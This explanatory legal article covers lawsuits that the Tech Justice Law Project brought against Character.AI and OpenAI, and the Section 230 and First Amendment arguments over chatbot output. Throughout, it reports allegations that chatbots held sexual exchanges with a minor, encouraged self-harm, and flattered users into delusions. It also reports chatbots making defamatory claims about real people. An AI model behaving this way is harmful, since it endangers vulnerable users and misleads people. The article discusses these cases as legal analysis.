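# The Tech Justice Law Project's arguments against First Amendment and Section 230 defenses in chatbot lawsuits

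## The lawsuits and the two legal protections at issue

The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), which now calls itself Tech Justice Law, is an American litigation and advocacy organization that sues technology companies on behalf of people who say the companies' products harmed them. Its founding director is the lawyer Meetali Jain. Since October 2024 it has brought a series of suits in which families and users allege that long conversations with a chatbot led to a suicide, a psychotic episode or some other psychological injury. TJLP usually works with other firms, most often the Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to bring product liability claims against social media companies. The trial firm McKool Smith joined TJLP in two suits in October 2026.

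Two federal protections could end such suits before anyone hears evidence. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from liability for material that other people supply. The First Amendment limits liability for speech. Whether either one applies depends largely on how courts classify the text a chatbot generates in reply to a user. TJLP and its co-counsel argue that neither protection covers this text, and that their cases are in any event about how the companies designed a product.

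### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando, Florida, in October 2024, with TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center as her lawyers. The main defendant, Character Technologies, runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk with chatbots that play roles such as fictional people, celebrities and therapists. TJLP's web page *Garcia v. Character Technologies* describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. No jury ever tested Garcia's account. The following are her allegations, as Judge Anne Conway set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

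Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He spent more time alone in his room, quit his basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and suspected social media. His parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide.

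Besides the company, Garcia sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as Google and its parent, Alphabet. She dropped Alphabet from the suit at the April 2025 hearing. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google as engineers on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. Garcia alleges that Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the two then left to build much the same thing on their own, later using Google's computing services. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which rehired both men.

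Garcia's main claims were negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Garcia also brought claims for deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The defendants moved to dismiss in January 2025. Conway heard argument on April 28 and issued her order on May 21. She dismissed the emotional distress claim and let the others proceed, allowing the product claims to the extent that they concern defects in the app. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech. The order contains no ruling on Section 230.

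On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google. It was a "settlement in principle", according to the filing quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026), and the parties still had to finalize it. Conway's court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court had ruled on Conway's order before the settlement.

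### The later suits

In December 2024 TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed a second case against the same defendants, in Texas, on behalf of two minors identified in court papers only by initials. According to TJLP's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*, several chatbots encouraged one of them, J.F., to harm himself. Part of a Texas case, apparently this one, was put on hold over whether a minor's claims belonged in private arbitration. Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge lifted the hold in October 2025, after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover the claims. According to AFP, the January 2026 settlements covered suits in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

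TJLP helped bring the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. TJLP investigated the case, helped prepare the original complaint and filed it jointly with Edelson PC, the firm that now represents the Raines. TJLP had left the case by mid-November 2025. This account of its role comes from a memorandum that TJLP and its co-counsel wrote that November, reproduced with the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Edelson PC (2026) describes the filing as its own.

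On November 6, 2025, TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it flattered and agreed with users to a harmful degree. In the November 2025 memorandum, the plaintiffs' lawyers also list as defects a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms that suggest empathy, and round-the-clock availability.

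The plaintiffs in all seven suits then asked for coordination, a California procedure that puts suits from different counties before one judge without merging them. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026 for twelve suits, which became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 in San Francisco. He also paused all challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over.

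The proceeding has grown quickly, and much of it is not TJLP's work. It included about two dozen suits at the time of a July hearing, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The latest count, from the small local outlet Focal News, is 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, December 1, 2026).

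TJLP (2026) announced three more suits on October 16, 2026 and expects them to join the San Francisco proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists those three and a fourth, *Gates v. OpenAI*, all filed on October 14. It also attributes a dozen earlier complaints against OpenAI to TJLP and its co-counsel, so the table below is incomplete.

| Filed | Suit against OpenAI | Alleged harm | TJLP's co-counsel |
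| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Raine | Death of a 16-year-old | Edelson PC (TJLP has since left) |
| November 2025 | Shamblin | Death of a 23-year-old | Social Media Victims Law Center, Lanier Law Firm |
| November 2025 | Lacey | Death of a 17-year-old | Social Media Victims Law Center |
| November 2025 | Fox | Death of the plaintiff's husband, 48 | Social Media Victims Law Center |
| November 2025 | Enneking | Death of the plaintiff's adult son | Social Media Victims Law Center |
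| November 2025 | Madden | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | Social Media Victims Law Center |
| November 2025 | Irwin | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | Social Media Victims Law Center |
| November 2025 | Brooks | Delusions | Social Media Victims Law Center |
| October 2026 | Habib | Death of a 15-year-old | Social Media Victims Law Center |
| October 2026 | Hill | Psychosis | McKool Smith |
| October 2026 | Works | Psychosis | McKool Smith |

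### Section 230

Ordinarily a publisher is legally responsible for what it prints, including letters from readers. In 1995 a New York court applied that rule to Prodigy, an early online service, over a message a user had posted, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year by passing Section 230. Its key sentence provides that nobody who runs or uses an "interactive computer service" shall be treated as "the publisher or speaker of any ...". Another clause bars state-law claims that are inconsistent with this rule, so Section 230 can defeat an ordinary state negligence suit.

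Most of the argument is over the word "another". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that people receive online. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but not the review site. If the site's own employees wrote the review, the site is the content provider and Section 230 does not protect it. Because the definition includes people who are responsible only "in part", a text can have more than one content provider. A site that helped write the review could therefore lose its protection even if the customer wrote most of it.

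Congress wrote Section 230 with message boards in mind, where it is usually clear who wrote each post. With a chatbot, the user types a question and the company's model composes the answer, using patterns learned from text by millions of other people. OpenAI has pleaded Section 230 as a defense in the ChatGPT litigation, so a court may have to decide who "provided" the answer.

### The First Amendment in a private lawsuit

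The First Amendment forbids Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the prohibition to the states. On its face, this has little to do with Megan Garcia's lawsuit, because she is a private citizen who sued a private company, and no legislature had banned chatbots.

The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a city official $500,000 in a libel suit over a newspaper advertisement about the civil rights movement. The Court held that the First Amendment applied even though the case was between private litigants, because a state court had used state law to penalize speech. The threat of ruinous damages can deter a newspaper from publishing much as the threat of a fine can. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court applied the principle to emotional injury. A jury had ruled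 for a dead marine's father against a church that picketed near the funeral. An appeals court set the verdict aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

Defendants have used the same reasoning against people who blame a film, a song or a game for a death. Conway's order cites two such suits, both of which failed. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a teenager who had killed a neighbor blamed years of television violence, and in *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), the family of a murdered Texas police officer blamed a Tupac Shakur album. Character Technologies argued that Garcia's suit was of the same kind, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a page by FIRE, a free speech group that thinks Conway gave the constitutional question too little attention.

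The First Amendment defense has limits. Speakers can still owe damages for fraud, for defamation (under stricter rules since *Sullivan*) and for inciting imminent lawless action. The defense also covers only speech, so a company cannot use it against a claim that its ladder collapsed. Where it does apply, though, it is harder to remove than Section 230, because Congress could repeal that statute or amend it to exclude chatbots but cannot override the Constitution by passing a law.

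### What a ruling on a motion to dismiss settles

A company that wants to end a suit early files a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether those facts could legally entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. The Supreme Court requires only "enough facts to state a claim to relief that is plausible on its face". California's state courts call their version of this motion a demurrer. First Amendment and Section 230 defenses both suit this stage well because a defendant can argue that the law bars the claim even if everything in the complaint happened.

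If the defendant wins the motion, the claim is over unless the judge allows the plaintiff to rewrite it. Conway dismissed Garcia's emotional distress claim without that permission. If the defendant loses, the case moves on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiff still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can usually raise the same legal defense again later, with evidence. As FIRE notes, the defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal in federal court. Surviving the motion still helps a plaintiff a great deal, because discovery is expensive for a company and can reveal internal records.

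When Conway denied the motion, she declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling was more cautious than TJLP's account of it, which says she "correctly concluded" that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires. Had the case not settled, Character Technologies could have argued again, on a fuller record, that the output was speech.

As a federal trial court ruling, her order also does not bind other judges, even in the same district, or Conway herself in a different case. Other judges may follow it if they find it persuasive. In California, trial judges must follow the published opinions of the state's Courts of Appeal, and Murphy designated the First Appellate District to review the coordinated cases. Schulman's rulings will therefore matter a good deal to the suits before him but will not bind other courts unless the First Appellate District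 or a higher court takes up the question. In their November 2025 memorandum, TJLP and its co-counsel noted a "paucity of appellate authority" on chatbot injuries and predicted demurrers on First Amendment grounds.

With so little precedent, judges may look to outsiders for help. An amicus, or "friend of the court," is a person or group that is not a party to the case but submits a written argument, called an amicus brief. Judges may borrow from the brief or ignore it. In *Garcia*, Conway received one from several amici who supported the plaintiff against the motions to dismiss.

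## Whether the output is the company's own content

The Tech Justice Law Project argues that Section 230 does not shield companies from liability for their chatbots' replies. The statute protects a service only when another content provider supplied the information, and a chatbot's replies come from a model that the company itself built and trained. On this argument, the company is responsible, at least "in part", for creating them.

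TJLP and its co-counsel have argued only briefly that a chatbot's output is the company's own content. Their *Garcia* complaint mostly alleges facts that would support the argument, such as that the founders "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the model behind Character.AI. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the sexual messages her son received came from "an AI chatbot that humans programmed". Pete Furlong, a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology who worked on the case, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that Section 230's protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", though he noted that no court had settled the matter.

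### Material contribution

The phrase "in part" needs some limit, because otherwise a website would lose its protection by correcting the spelling in a user's post. Many courts therefore ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses three cases that help show how courts draw this distinction.

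Roommates.com ran a site for people looking for housemates. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar housing discrimination claims over the site's search and email systems, which limited listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. The court held that the statute did bar claims over an open text box where users described the housemate they wanted, even if some users wrote something discriminatory.

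In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that Google's search results made it look as if he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google kept its Section 230 protection because its software had made small automatic edits to other people's text, and those edits did not create the alleged defamation. The website in *FTC v. Accusearch* lost its protection because it had paid other people to obtain confidential telephone records.

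So a plaintiff in a chatbot case has to show that the model wrote the harmful part of the conversation, not just some of it. If a reply encourages a teenager to hurt himself, the encouragement is the harmful part, and TJLP's side can argue that the company's model wrote it.

### Objections

In 2023 Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, made the opposing case in the Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She has since changed her mind, but a company defending itself today would probably start with the same arguments.

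Miers argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types something, so the user provides the content. In a comment below the article, she called this the strongest argument for protection. Character Technologies could add that its users create characters that other people talk to.

The reply is that asking for an answer is different from writing it, so a boy who types that he feels hopeless has not written the chatbot's response. Users make custom characters by entering a name, a description and a "definition". Garcia alleged that these characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway repeated the allegation in her order, which Garcia attached to her testimony, and said it was uncertain how much influence the user has. Discovery might have shown how much of a given reply came from the user's description, but the case settled first.

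The objection is stronger when the user dictates the harmful text or works hard to get around the safeguards. Miers thinks liability is difficult to justify when a user works hard to get around reasonable safeguards.

In her other main argument in 2023, Miers compared a model's output to the snippets under a Google search result, or to autocomplete, because the model learns from material that millions of other people wrote. Two federal trial courts had held that Section 230 protects search engines from defamation claims over the search terms they suggest, because those suggestions only reflected what other people had connected with the plaintiff's name.

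Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* replies that this argument should fail when the plaintiff can prove that a false statement did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. Miers's theory would therefore imply that a novelist writes nothing of her own. Miers conceded in the comments that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest".

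This argument is strongest in defamation cases, where one can search for an earlier source of the false statement. It is weaker in TJLP's cases, because the internet already contains plenty of text that romanticizes suicide. The better argument in those cases is that the chatbot wrote a new message in response to what the user had just said, as it did with Sewell Setzer. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that courts are comfortable protecting a service that pulls out quotations and snippets, but that chatbots "generate new, organic outputs personalized to a user's prompt".

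The neutral-tool objection comes from the Roommates.com case. The site's open text box worked the same way for everyone, whatever they typed, and Miers thought ChatGPT was essentially the same kind of tool. Other courts have reasoned similarly about recommendation algorithms. One federal appeals court held that Facebook does not create or develop content when its software matches posts to users by criteria that apply to any content.

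But in those cases someone else had written the post, and the court had to decide whether the service's handling of it made the service a co-author. A chatbot's output may have no outside author. The Congressional Research Service noted that a court could deny protection without deciding whether the chatbot is a neutral tool, if it found that the AI provider had created the output. TJLP and its co-counsel would also dispute that the tool is neutral, since they allege that OpenAI released a sycophantic model.

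A company might also argue that the chatbot is the "other" content provider. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* raises the possibility and quotes Volokh's objection that giving companies immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with no recourse "against anyone". The statutory definition covers a "person or entity", and it would be odd to count a company's own software as an entity separate from the company.

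Miers now rejects the idea too. She told Reason that chatbots are tightly controlled systems that reflect their developers' intentions, so the developers at least partly create the output and Section 230 doesn't protect them. This view helps plaintiffs on Section 230 but complicates TJLP's First Amendment argument that the output has no human speaker. Miers would like a new immunity designed for generative AI.

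Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, took the plaintiffs' side from the start. In 2023 he said that the law protects a service only if it did not contribute to creating the content, and that when ChatGPT creates something unlawful, "Section 230 will not be a defense". But judges interpret the text Congress passed and give little weight to what a legislator says about it decades later.

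### The grey area

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital rights group that usually defends Section 230. Its *Generative AI and Section 230*, from February 2026, argues for protecting a company whose AI only aggregates what is already online, even if the material is defamatory, but not a company whose AI fabricates harmful content. Cases are harder when the output blends the user's input with the model's, because it is hard to tell which of them made it harmful. EFF wants courts to decide these cases one by one and thinks Congress would struggle to write a good rule. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 altogether, but their bill did not pass.

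Four kinds of output that a user might see in a single evening show how much depends on the details.

If the person who created a character wrote its opening greeting, and the app displays the greeting word for word, that person is "another information content provider" and the company has the ordinary Section 230 defense, much as it would for a post on a message board. The company could still lose the defense if it had required or encouraged creators to write unlawful greetings.

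The company again has a good argument if the chatbot repeats the user's own sentence back to him, because the words are his. Context can weaken that argument. If a user writes that his family would be better off without him and the chatbot answers with the same sentence, changing only the pronouns, the repetition is a form of agreement. The model added that agreement, and it may be what causes the harm.

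Chatbot output most resembles a search snippet when it accurately quotes a passage from a website, and the quotation would be protected under both EFF's account and Sharma's. That protection would not cover anything the model added, such as a sentence recommending the method the passage describes.

The last case is a newly composed reply that encourages self-harm. The argument against Section 230 is strongest here because nobody outside the company wrote the reply, and the encouragement is what the plaintiff complains of. TJLP's complaints rely heavily on exchanges of this kind. But a real conversation may include thousands of messages that mix all four kinds, so a court might have to sort through them before deciding which ones Section 230 covers.

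### What the defendants have pleaded

Character Technologies did not make Section 230 one of its main arguments in *Garcia*. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, summarized the company's motion to dismiss as three arguments: the First Amendment protects expressive content from this kind of suit, users have a right to receive the speech, and product liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas. Conway likewise described the defendants' main arguments as the First Amendment and the claim that Character.AI is not a product. In October 2025, Furlong said the company had still not claimed Section 230.

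Furlong took this as a sign that AI companies know the defense is probably not valid. That may be right, but the omission is weak evidence, because a defendant in federal court can leave a defense out of its motion and still plead it later in its answer. Character Technologies had not necessarily given up the defense.

It also had tactical reasons to wait. Calvert pointed out that the argument from users' rights lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. Section 230 would have raised a very similar question directly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* similarly explains *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement. OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but relied on ordinary defamation law, which avoided the risk of a bad precedent. According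 to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, OpenAI won in May 2025 partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact.

OpenAI raised Section 230 as a defense in its November 2025 answer in *Raine*. In an answer, a defendant responds to the complaint and lists its defenses but does not have to argue them in full. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports another argument from the same filings, that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions.

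Winning on the misuse argument would not establish the Section 230 defense, though OpenAI points to the user in both. Misuse is about what caused the death, and OpenAI could in principle win on it even if its model wrote every harmful word. Section 230 requires OpenAI to show that someone else provided the information for which the Raines want to hold it liable.

### Rulings on AI-generated content

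As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 24, 2026), concerns advertisements. The plaintiffs sued over an investment scam on Meta's platforms and alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools to help make the ads. The federal court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230.

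According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, the court imagined a scammer asking for an ad that promised astronomical weekly returns, and Meta's tool responding with new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a pitch for a "proven system". The court wrote that the scammers "did not come up with that (patently fraudulent) language ..."

This directly answers the objection about prompts and helps TJLP. The court attributed the ad's wording to Meta even though the hypothetical scammer had asked for a fraudulent ad, and someone who tells a chatbot that he is in despair has asked for much less.

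Baran and colleagues criticize the court's theory as unprecedented. They think a generative tool should count as neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. They also think the court could have said only that Meta materially contributed to the ads, without treating Meta as their creator. That distinction makes little difference under Section 230, since a company loses its protection either way. *Bouck* has clearer limits as a precedent. Like Conway's order, it is only a trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss, and it concerns an ad tool rather than a companion chatbot.

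Courts have ruled more favorably for companies that use AI on other people's material. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same district court held that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection by moderating posts with generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided on the same day as *Bouck*, the court protected AI tools that only increase engagement with advertisements, as Baran and colleagues read it. Both rulings are consistent with *Bouck* because a third party supplied the content in each case.

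*Starbuck v. Google* involves an actual chatbot. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let his defamation claims proceed. Claims Journal reported that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage and left the novel questions for later. Its account mentions no ruling on Section 230, so the case shows that a suit over a chatbot's own statements can survive a motion to dismiss, but not how the statute applies to them.

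The Regional Court of Munich went further under German law, temporarily barring Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt's *liability* page, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, partly because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. An American court would have to reach that result through the wording of Section 230, but the observation about those connections would still apply.

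### When a company can appeal

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case has no automatic right to appeal immediately. The company may therefore have to pay for discovery and a trial first. The case, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, arose from thousands of lawsuits over allegedly addictive social media. TJLP joined an amicus brief in the appeal.

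Federal law normally allows one appeal, after a final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that conclusively settle an important question, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it immunity from being sued at all, so an appeal after trial would come too late to protect that immunity. It relied on the statute's words "No cause of action may be brought".

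The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It read those words as part of an ordinary rule that overrides inconsistent state laws, and held that Section 230 is a defense to liability. A company can raise such a defense on appeal after losing the case. The court added that a Section 230 ruling is rarely separate from the merits, because a judge must check whether each claim treats the company as the publisher of someone else's content.

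A defendant can still ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge refused when Meta asked to appeal an earlier ruling in the litigation. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected on EFF's behalf that smaller services without Meta's resources will have to pay to fight suits that Section 230 would eventually defeat. These costs also make the ruling valuable to plaintiffs, because a defendant facing years of expense has more reason to settle.

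However, the ruling offers little help in TJLP's current cases against OpenAI. It interprets a statute about federal appeals and binds federal courts in the western states, while the ChatGPT suits are in San Francisco Superior Court. If Schulman rejects a Section 230 defense there, OpenAI can ask California's Court of Appeal to issue a writ and step in early, but the court can refuse.

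## Whether chatbot output is speech

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive a chatbot's words, and that making the company pay damages for those words would violate that right. They did not argue that the chatbot has First Amendment rights of its own. Megan Garcia's lawyers replied that the chatbot's words are not speech.

### The argument from intent

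Garcia's lawyers set out their position in a brief of March 21, 2025. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, and O'Shea, in *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights*, both quote from it. The main argument has four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects human expression, which requires a person who intends to convey an idea or meaning.
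2. A language model has no intentions. It generates sentences without understanding them, and no person decides what each one will say.
3. The chatbot's output is therefore not speech.
4. Listeners' rights derive from a human speaker, so users have no right to receive the output.

For the first step, the lawyers cited *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who burned an American flag at a protest. Burning something is not usually speech, so the Court asked whether he meant to convey a particular message and whether onlookers were likely to understand it. Courts use this expressive conduct test to decide whether an act communicates enough to be protected as speech.

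To argue that chatbot output lacks intent, the lawyers compared the model to a parrot and called its output "probabilistic computations", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). One of them, Matthew Bergman, told Bloomberg Government in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that developers set some rough parameters and the chatbot is then "on its own". This matters because a developer who meant to say something through the chatbot would supply that intent.

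The lawyers also relied on *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), a case about a talking cat named Blackie. His owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech and asked the public for contributions. When the city made them buy a business license, they sued, partly on free speech grounds. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Conway, refused to hear a free speech claim on the cat's behalf. The judges wrote that Blackie was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights and that, in any case, he "can clearly speak for himself". Garcia's lawyers took this to mean that the First Amendment defense fails unless the speaker is a person.

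They added that Character Technologies could not assert the rights of its users, who were not parties to the case. They also argued that even if the output was speech, the First Amendment would not protect speech that furthers harmful conduct. At most, they said, Conway should apply intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test that many restrictions on speech survive.

Three youth groups, Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance, supported Garcia in an amicus brief drafted by students at a University of Colorado law clinic. The groups described a language model as an advanced form of autocomplete. Given the sentence "Today, I walked my …", it is far more likely to produce "dog" than "iguana" because people write "walked my dog" far more often, and this requires no knowledge of what a dog is. The legal argument does not depend on this description, because even a much more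 capable model would not be a person under *Miles*.

The groups' second argument, as Grigic summarizes it in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, is that the law denies copyright to works that no human created, so it should deny them First Amendment protection too. This analogy is weak because copyright gives authors control over their work, while the First Amendment also protects people who want to read works that nobody owns, such as a government report.

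The groups' most cautious argument was procedural. According to Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression Supporting Mother* (2025), they asked Conway to let the case reach discovery so that she could learn how the technology works and who controls it before deciding whether its output is speech.

### The argument from the listener

Character Technologies told Conway that she did not need to decide who was speaking, because the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive information and ideas. It quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". It also cited Supreme Court cases that protected listeners even though the speakers had no clear rights.

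The company argued that the intent requirement Garcia relied on comes from the test for expressive conduct, which covers acts like burning a flag. It said that words are "pure speech", and that courts protect a novel without first asking what the novelist meant. Garcia quoted dozens of messages in her complaint and sought damages for their content, so the company argued that she was plainly suing over words. It dismissed *Miles* as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote" that did not address listeners' rights.

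The company also relied on the failed suits over songs, games and television. Besides *Zamora* and *Davidson*, these include *Watters v. TSR*, in which a mother blamed her son's suicide on Dungeons & Dragons, and *Wilson v. Midway Games*, in which a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The facts resemble Garcia's, but people wrote the rulebooks, scripts and lyrics in those cases, so the rulings help the company only if chatbot output is also speech.

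Last, the company argued that the changes Garcia wanted would restrict the conversations of millions of other users, and that the threat of damages would deter the whole industry. Garcia had asked, among other things, that characters not appear to be real people or tell personal anecdotes.

### Conway's reasoning

In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Conway first held, against Garcia, that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. A litigant normally cannot rely on someone else's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position.

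Garcia won a minor point in a footnote, where Judge Conway cited *Miles* and wrote that a chatbot is not a person with rights under the Bill of Rights. This did little to help Garcia's case because no one had claimed that a chatbot has such rights.

The defendants still had to show that what users received was speech. Conway agreed with them that the intent requirement belongs to the expressive conduct test. But she reasoned that courts use that test to decide whether conduct is similar enough to speech, and they do so by checking whether it is expressive, so speech itself must be expressive. She did not adopt Garcia's rule that a speaker must intend a particular message, but the defendants could not win merely by pointing out that the output consists of words.

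This is the most contestable step in the ruling. Courts ask whether burning a flag is expressive because people do not normally use flags that way to communicate, but it does not follow that they must ask the same about sentences. Conway herself quoted another judge's remark that pure speech has never needed a "particularized message". The Supreme Court has given Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" as an example of protected expression. Garcia's side could answer that Carroll meant to write nonsense, and that courts have rarely had to ask whether a sentence had an author.

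The defendants had compared Character.AI's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media. Conway asked how they were alike. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media company's selection of other people's posts as expression. Conway found that the defendants had not explained why either reason applied to "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model).

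Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts supporting a certain position carries out its owner's choice. She was less sure that a human being has made an expressive choice when the owner tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relies on a language model to determine what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this second example "at this stage of the litigation", so she was not prepared to hold that it was speech. She left the question for later, which was roughly what the youth groups had asked for.

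FIRE (2025) objected that Barrett had written only for herself, about facts not before the Court, and had said only that the answer "might" be different. Clay Calvert's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (AEI, 2025) added that Barrett was asking whether companies make editorial choices about other people's posts, whereas Conway had just accepted that *Garcia* was about users' right to receive newly written text. Calvert and FIRE both thought *Brown* answered whether chatbot output is speech, since a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character uses character and dialogue.

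Calvert's criticism is the more serious one. If the rights at stake belong to users, it is not obvious why it should matter that the company made no choice. Garcia argued that people have a right to receive words only when a human being is speaking. If that is correct, the lack of a choice would matter, but Conway did not say whether it is.

On its case page, TJLP credits Conway with a finding about human intent that she did not make. In another summary, TJLP goes further and states flatly that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway's critics have also overstated the ruling. NetChoice, a technology trade group, described it as a decision that the First Amendment does not protect generative AI outputs.

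### The request for an immediate appeal

Character Technologies asked Conway to let the Eleventh Circuit review the First Amendment question immediately. Federal law allows this when an order depends on a debatable question of law and an early answer could end the case sooner. On June 23, 2025, FIRE submitted a brief supporting the request, as did EFF jointly with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital rights group. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, also an industry group, did the same.

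Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reported on July 8 that Judge Conway had rejected four motions to file amicus briefs on the request to certify an appeal because she thought the briefs would not help her decide it. According to Mealey's, Garcia's side granted that the speech question might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts", but said that an early answer would do little to move the lawsuit along.

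Conway had denied the request by July 15. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she did so because the case would go forward even if the defendants won the appeal, and because the appeals court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations, not just a question of law. FIRE had argued the opposite on both points.

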